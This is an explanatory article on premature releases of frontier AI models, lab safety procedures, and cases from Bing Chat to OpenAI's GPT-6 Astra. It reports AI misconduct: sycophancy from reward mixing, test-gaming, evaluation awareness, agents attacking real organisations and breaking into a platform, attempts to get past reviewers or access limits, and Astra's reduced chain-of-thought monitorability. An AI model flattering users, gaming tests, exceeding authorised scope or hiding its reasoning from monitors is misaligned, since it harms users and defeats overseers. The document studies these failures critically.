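# Early release of partly understood AI models and the departure of safety staff from frontier labs

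## What does it mean to release a model that is only partly understood?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. They test each new model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before releasing it, but they still only partly understand it. The tests cover only a sample of its behaviour, and nobody at the lab can reliably explain its inner workings or predict what it will do in a new situation. Critics have accused labs of releasing some models too early, before finishing tests or resolving serious dangers.

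Over the same years, many of the labs' safety staff have left, some after open disputes with their employers. Safety staff are the employees who work on dangerous-capability testing, safeguards, safety reporting, related policy, or alignment, which is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Early releases may be driving these people out, but the evidence is hard to understand without some knowledge of how a lab builds, tests and approves a model.

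### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input text to calculate what text is likely to come next. The weights start out random. In the first phase of training, the computer takes a passage from an enormous body of text, predicts the next word or part of a word, compares its prediction with the actual text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model produces fluent prose and working code and has absorbed a great many facts, because all of that helps it predict the next word.

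A further phase, reinforcement learning, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Engineers set tasks, score the results with human raters or automatic graders, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses this method to train its reasoning models to produce a long "chain of thought" before they answer. (A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, known faults and safeguards. Some labs call it a model card.)

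Engineers choose the texts, the tasks and the scoring, but the model's behaviour comes from the adjustments made during training rather than a written list of rules. If the scoring rewards something slightly different from what the engineers intended, the model learns what was rewarded. For example, a grader that checks whether a program passes ten tests will also reward a program that contains the ten expected answers without solving the problem.

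This is also why the makers can't look up what a model will do. In ordinary software, a programmer who wonders what happens when a customer enters a negative number can find the line that handles it. A model has no such line, because each behaviour depends on huge numbers of weights and each weight plays a part in many behaviours. Researchers have traced some concepts and habits to patterns inside the network, but not nearly enough to predict a model's behaviour in general. The chain of thought helps, since an overseer can read it, but it may leave out some of what shaped the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning and actions.

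The labs do not dispute any of this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called such cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability.

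### What testing can and cannot show

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or conduct before people outside the testing team are allowed to use it. Tests of ability and tests of conduct have different limits.

A test of a model's abilities establishes only a minimum. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to draw out everything that a determined attacker could get from the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings, with the best supporting software they have. Even so, OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The tests also measure stand-ins for the real danger. No lab asks a model to make a pathogen, so testers check, for example, whether it can troubleshoot the laboratory steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company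 wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, states that some automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached that level because it could not rule this out.

With conduct, the limit is partly plain arithmetic. Suppose a lab worries that a model will delete a user's files without permission. Testers run 1,000 independent trials and it never happens. If the true rate of the fault is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

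(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.003, or about 3 in 1,000.

A fault that occurs in more than about 3 in 1,000 uses would have shown up in the trials at least 95% of the time, so the lab can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The rate could still be anywhere from zero to just under that limit, and near the limit a million uses would bring about 3,000 deletions. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of never appearing in the trials, and would then occur about 1,000 times in the first million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the lab would need about three million trials without a failure for each kind of fault.

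People who want the model to fail increase the risk because they can keep trying. If each attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) has a 3 in 1,000 chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI accounts for this when scoring some of its tests. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help on any of the attacker's allotted tries.

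The bound of 3 in 1,000 is optimistic because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand prompts built from one template are closer to a few dozen separate trials than to a thousand. Real use also includes situations that no tester thought of. A lab may test a model thoroughly as a coding assistant, and then a customer connects it to a hospital's booking system and leaves it running overnight. The trials included nothing like that, so the bound does not apply there. Differences between tests and real use can make a model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that it built some of its test sets from deliberately hard cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

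Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is an even more serious problem. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in tests and very little else. Running more trials reduces random error but not this bias, much as more laboratory runs would not have exposed the Volkswagen diesels whose software cut emissions only during official tests.

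OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge limits to what their tests can show. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI counts cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, but it can count only those where the reasoning appears in the chain of thought. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard against sabotage by AI systems, but declines to guarantee this because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing."

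Testing is still very useful. When a test finds a fault, the fault is real and the lab can work on it before launch. A clean result is weaker evidence, but labs usually rely on clean results when they decide to release a model.

### From finished training to launch

A lab's safety framework is its written policy on which dangers it tests for and what must be in place before it trains or releases a model. Labs often release models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is use by the lab's own staff and systems before, or instead of, public release. It can carry its own risks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made a set of alignment tests a condition of internal use.

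The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns only "severe harm," meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area, OpenAI defines a "High" capability level, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which calls for them even during development.

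1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper work first, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to provoke failures.
3. If the model has reached one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards stand in the way, how well they work and how much risk remains. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, or limiting access to vetted customers.
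4. Outside testers may examine the model or its safeguards. OpenAI promises this only where it judges that a launch warrants it and where suitable testers are available.
5. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited launch.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
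7. OpenAI publishes the system card, with the scope of the tests, their results and the reasoning behind the decision.

The advisory group can therefore recommend a delay but cannot impose one. The chief executive may accept any remaining risk and may decide without the group's participation; OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster." The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which ranks above the chief executive, can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having authority to hold back a release until safety concerns are resolved. However, the committee has to choose to use that authority, because the framework does not require its approval before a launch.

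These rules may not last. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents had broken into during a test that July.)

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, the main document is instead a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. System cards still accompany individual launches, and a model significantly more capable than any the company has already publicly analysed gets its own risk analysis. Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is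 in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, are informed afterwards.

The one exception is that both the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk," the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, mainly when a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public report. Even then, the reviewers may give their verdict after the two officers have decided.

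The officer's approval is the closest thing to a safety veto in either company's rules, and the procedure does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The current policy contains no such general promise. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing," and commits to delay only in particular competitive situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its rivals. At both companies, then, whether a worrying test result delays a launch depends mostly on the judgment of one or two people.

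### When a release counts as premature

"Too early" needs a definition that someone could check. A release is premature if it meets at least one of these tests:

- Timing: the lab released the model before it had finished the testing or reporting it had planned.
- Knowledge: the lab's own documents admit a serious danger that it had not resolved.
- Outcome: the lab had to reverse the release because of a fault that testing could have found.

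The timing test is the easiest to apply because it mostly depends on dates, but a lab that plans very little testing will always finish on time. The knowledge test identifies labs that saw a danger and went ahead, but a company can fail it for publishing a frank system card, while one that looked less closely or wrote less down passes.

The outcome test needs the most care because, once a fault has made the news, hindsight makes it seem obvious that someone should have looked for it, when before launch it was one of thousands of things that might have gone wrong. If two labs each run the same 1,000 trials on models with the same 1-in-1,000 fault, there is a fair chance that one will see the fault and repair it while the other sees nothing, releases the model and has to withdraw it. Judged by outcome alone, the second lab was reckless, though it was as diligent as the first, and a lab that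 skipped its tests and got lucky was careful. The test therefore counts only faults that testing could have found, and the fair way to apply it is to ask what a reasonable tester would have tried with the knowledge and tools available on the day of release. People can still disagree about the answer, especially for labs that practise iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and using what goes wrong to improve the safeguards, because these labs expect to find some faults after launch.

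"Partly understood" is not on the list of things that make a release premature, because it describes every current frontier model, including those that labs tested for months and released without incident. If it were enough, every release would be premature, and the word would no longer distinguish a rushed launch from a careful one. Some people believe that no company should release, or even train, systems it cannot explain. That is a serious position, but it is an objection to building frontier models at all, and more weeks of testing before a launch would not answer it.

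## Which models were released before testing or reporting was finished?

Several companies have released models after skipping, rushing or overriding their own checks. The earliest well-documented case involves Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and built OpenAI's models into its products. In an account of its safety policies, Microsoft says the two companies set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. If a model reached a capability level the companies had agreed on, the board had to review it before its first release or first use in a product.

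### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the episode to Roose (2024) of *The New York Times*. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft started the test without the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and by this account did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the system more widely.

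Microsoft at first denied this, with spokesman Frank Shaw saying in the original version of the story, which the NZ Herald reprinted, that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After publication, Shaw acknowledged that Microsoft had run "a small flight," an experiment on a fraction of live users, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the experiment beforehand but approved it later. The claim that the board did nothing after hearing of the strange behaviour still rests on Kokotajlo's second-hand account.

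OpenAI's own directors did not know about the test either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, lists this among the reasons the directors came to distrust Altman, the chief executive. In the winter of 2022, Altman also told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

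A similar dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. It came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the events, gave sworn testimony that fits this claim. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered no.

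Musk and Murati both run companies that compete with OpenAI, so neither is a neutral witness. But Murati was testifying under penalty of perjury about a conversation she took part in, which makes this better evidence than most of what outsiders have about OpenAI's decisions. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Molo could prove the facts, and had no view on whether they were true. His principle is still sound, because if nobody reviewed the model, the company didn't know beforehand that it would be safe.

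### Bing Chat

Microsoft did test the chatbot it added to Bing in February 2023. *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023) dates the company's first exploratory work on GPT-4 to the late summer of 2022, when its staff and OpenAI's tried to provoke harmful answers from the model with no extra safeguards in place. Other experts later attacked the finished Bing product over many rounds. For testing at scale, Microsoft's staff wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, had an AI agent play the user, and had GPT-4 label the transcripts under guidelines adapted from those human linguists use. Microsoft also first opened the product to people on a waiting list. Shaw told Roose that a predecessor of the safety board had approved this release.

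Microsoft had received a warning on November 23, 2022, when a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on its support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned hostile. When Gupta spoke of reporting it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found them similar to those that users got from Bing three months later. The Microsoft representative who answered on the forum seemed to have no idea what Gupta was talking about.

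OpenAI reportedly objected too. Unnamed people familiar with the partnership told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had urged Microsoft early in 2023 to slow down, because the model needed more training before it went into a search engine. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises the *Journal* article.

Within days of the launch, Bing's chatbot told Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Other users posted similar exchanges. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, Microsoft traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to take on the user's tone. Microsoft kept the product running but restricted it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled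 out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported a new limit of five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply.

Microsoft executives defended the release as the only way to learn. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises this attitude and cites Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi, who had said that a company has to get a product out and test it with people.

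Microsoft had already been testing with people, though Scott may be right that the fault was hard to find in a lab. If Gupta's complaint was genuine, the pilot had produced a clear example of the fault, and Microsoft either missed it or launched anyway. The company also had reason to look out for hostile behaviour because it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after the bot began posting racist messages.

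It is less clear which model Gupta was talking to. Microsoft described Sydney as a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Its later admission shows that an early GPT-4 handled some of the Indian traffic, but not that it wrote the replies Gupta received. Semafor pointed out in 2023 that Microsoft had not at first revealed its tests of the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned from them.

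### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, 2023, and called it an experiment. A month later, Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported, based on internal messages and interviews with 18 current and former employees, that employees who tried Bard before launch had called it a liar. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had written a widely read internal message asking colleagues not to launch Bard.

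Google also had a formal review. According to Alba and Love, members of the company's responsible-AI team concluded in a risk evaluation submitted in March that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. The team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai disputed part of this account. She said that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

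The two versions differ over who made the decision, but in both, the reviewers saw serious risks and Google launched Bard soon afterwards. The guardrails and the word "experiment" may have addressed some of the objections, but a disclaimer does little to protect someone who asks about diving and believes a fluent answer. Google kept Bard public while improving it.

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

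By 2024 OpenAI had a written procedure for catastrophic dangers, the first version of its Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o, launched on May 13, 2024, was the first big chance to use it. *The Washington Post*, in a story republished by the Sun Journal, reported that testers had to fit the evaluation into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

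A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously but took the company's side, agreed about the week but interpreted it differently. The team had known that time would be short, so it began rehearsing weeks ahead to be able to start the tests as soon as the model was ready. It also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews such results, that it would have little time to study them. In April the company's leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

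The representative said the week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards decided not to work that way again. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work. She also promised more time in future.

The fallback plan is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI would have launched whatever the tests showed. It is a weaker answer to the worry about haste. A team can run a prepared set of tests in a week, but an odd result may need days of follow-up before anyone can tell whether it is alarming, and the advisory group had little time to ask for that. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and no catastrophe followed. What upset many of them was seeing OpenAI treat the new procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered. (Jan Leike, who led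 a team on the control of future AI systems, resigned days after the launch.)

OpenAI published its full report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. Until then the public had only a brief statement that the model had scored no higher than "medium" for any catastrophic risk.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. This is the best-documented case of the period because the company published its own account a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

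The problem arose during reinforcement learning, where several scores together determine which answers the model learns to give. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how that can happen with invented numbers, suppose a user shares a poor business plan. A frank reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 on the thumbs score, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the main score counts for 90% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.54. If each counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. Once the main score's weight drops below 62.5%, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has asked for it.

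The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

1. **Automated tests.** These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good.
2. **Hands-on testing by staff.** Experienced model designers talked with the new version at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks." Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
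3. **Safety tests.** The ones that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and for made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no launch test for sycophancy.
4. **A trial with a small number of users.** OpenAI compared the new version with the old one on measures such as thumbs-up rates and usage. The users seemed to like the new one.

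OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few expert testers, and it went with the numbers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this the biggest miss in the affair. It was a miss partly because the user trial was unlikely to catch the fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well because of the fault. The staff testers provided the only check that did not depend on a score, and they had noticed that something seemed wrong.

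The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and complaints over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw problems with the model's behavior. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the worst of the problems. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

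OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call." It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trial looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to list the known limits of even minor updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

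Testing could have found this fault. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at Anthropic had published ways of measuring it in 2023. OpenAI finished all the tests it had planned, but none of them was for sycophancy. More time would not have helped much unless someone had used it to write that test. OpenAI deserves credit for the quick withdrawal and for its candid review, without which outsiders would not know about the testers' doubts.

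### Models with late, partial or missing reports

In 2025 critics also began to object that labs were launching powerful models without publishing a safety report. A lab can test a model for months and publish nothing, or publish a long report on a few shallow tests, but without a report readers cannot tell what testing was done. The risks were also growing. By April 2025, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes, OpenAI and Anthropic had each found that their most advanced models were close to giving meaningful help to amateurs trying to make biological weapons. Leading labs had also voluntarily promised openness, to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

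Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model on the market, on March 25, 2025, without publishing a report. *Fortune* reported in April that this broke the company's promises. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the model had already been through safety tests, and that a report would follow once it was generally available. The experimental label made little practical difference because the public could already use the model. Google published a short model card on April 16. Critics said it lacked detail, partly because it did not mention the company's own safety framework. Google published a full technical report, with results on dangerous capabilities, in June. The evidence suggests that the report was late, but nobody has shown that the tests were.

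OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025. The company told TechCrunch that the model would not get its own system card because it was "not a frontier model". This argument has some merit, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than OpenAI's best reasoning models and a weaker model is less likely to bring a new catastrophic danger. But OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as a major improvement on GPT-4o, especially at coding, and had earlier called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

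OpenAI did not always publish a safety report before release, even for models it called frontier models. In February 2025 it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing a safety report that described it as a frontier model.

Outsiders soon found problems with GPT-4.1 that a report might have covered. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, found that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o after both were further trained on insecure code. The security company SplxAI found in simulated tests that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse than GPT-4o. In May, OpenAI published some results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page that compared its models on refusals, jailbreaks and factual errors, but these covered much less than a system card would.

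The company was also promising less testing in general. The day after the launch, it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of quietly dropping an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, again without a report. The Grok chatbot had just praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed a change to the bot's instructions rather than the underlying model, so the posts are poor evidence about Grok 4 itself, though they suggest the company's checks were weak. Researchers at rival labs, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, publicly criticised the launch. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company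 had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results until it released a model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch.

Microsoft ran its own tests on Grok 4 while considering it for its cloud service. It took longer than it had earlier that year with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it approved unusually quickly at its chief executive's urging. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), citing The Verge, reports that the company's red team, the staff who attack a model to find its faults, had produced "ugly" findings. Microsoft therefore offered the model only to selected customers in a private preview. TechStory also attributes the story to people familiar with the matter, so the sources remain anonymous and the findings unpublished. If the account is right, a few weeks of testing by a customer found faults serious enough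 to delay a wider launch, while members of the public were already using the model.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in early 2026, it published a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a related model. Pro versions use more computation on each answer, which can make them better at hard problems, including dangerous ones. OpenAI may well have tested Pro internally, or had reason to believe that the results for Thinking would also apply to Pro, but readers of the card could not check. OpenAI is not known to have published a separate card for Pro since. Outside safety researchers complained that the most capable version had no card.

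### How the cases score

The table shows the results of the timing, knowledge and outcome tests for a premature release. In the timing column, a safety report counts as planned if the lab had publicly committed to publishing reports on models of that kind.

| Case | Timing | Knowledge | Outcome | Does the evidence rest on anonymous sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India (2022) | Yes: no prior approval from the safety board | No | No | No: Microsoft confirmed the missing approval |
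| Bing Chat (February 2023) | No | Unclear: OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft | Partly: Microsoft limited chats but kept the product | Only for OpenAI's warning |
| Bard (March 2023) | No | Yes, by report: reviewers judged it not ready | No | Largely, though Gennai confirmed that reviewers had listed risks |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Alleged: no safety review | No | No | No: claims in court and sworn testimony |
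| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Tests disputed; full report almost three months late | No | No | Yes for the pressure on staff and the one-week test |
| Deep Research (February 2025) | Report weeks late | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Report three weeks late, and thin at first | No | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Disputed: OpenAI denied that it needed a report | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | No | No | Yes: withdrawn within days | No: OpenAI's own review |
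| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Report six weeks late | No | No | Only for Microsoft's "ugly" findings |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (early 2026) | Partly: the card left out the Pro version | No | No | No |

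## Why did OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra and then cancel its successor?

Critics in 2025 mostly complained about late or missing reports. OpenAI published a long and frank system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. In the card, OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating for cyberattacks and said the model's misconduct had become harder to detect. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had behaved worse in tests.

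### The summer before the release

OpenAI's best model before Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to go beyond its instructions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability with live internet access and some safety filters turned off. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from another lab. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that month.

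On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, which was still unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model specifically over its hacking ability.

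On August 18 OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work on models. Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment." Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra itself was misbehaving.

*Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that the company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. Some smaller experiments were still on hold when Astra came out.

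### The Critical rating

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model to receive the rating.

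One piece of evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine used by Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second set from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports scores on this set of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. While working on the second set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

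Outside testers also found large gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra did much better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, though neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. AISI later tested Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately left a way in, and both solved it (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

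OpenAI relied on several safeguards to make the release acceptable. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreak prompts about hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for Sol. Automatic filters were meant to catch many of the harmful requests that Astra didn't refuse. The public version would review code and fix flaws but refuse to write working attacks, and OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers.

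### Better behaviour, but harder to monitor

OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the tests in the system card. Several of the tests were deliberately hard, and OpenAI ran most of them without the safeguards that protect ordinary users.

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
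| Looked for a way past a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits decoy system during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, under the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

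These are big improvements. Sol's rate on the decoy test is 48% and 56% in OpenAI's other documents, but Astra's is zero in all of them. OpenAI wrote the tests in the first two rows after Astra finished training, so Astra could not have learned the answers.

The last row is harder to interpret. OpenAI had both models continue its staff's real coding sessions, and an automatic monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's reveals less than Sol's. Some of the drop from 73 flags for Sol to 34 for Astra could therefore be misconduct that the monitor missed. Poorer detection could explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misconduct less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely, partly because the first four rows depend on what the models did rather than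 on what they wrote about it. Even at Astra's lower rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

The drop in monitorability had two main causes. First, Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and it can do more without writing any reasoning. Second, it has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave the models arbitrary rules for writing their reasoning and compared chains of thought of similar length. Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

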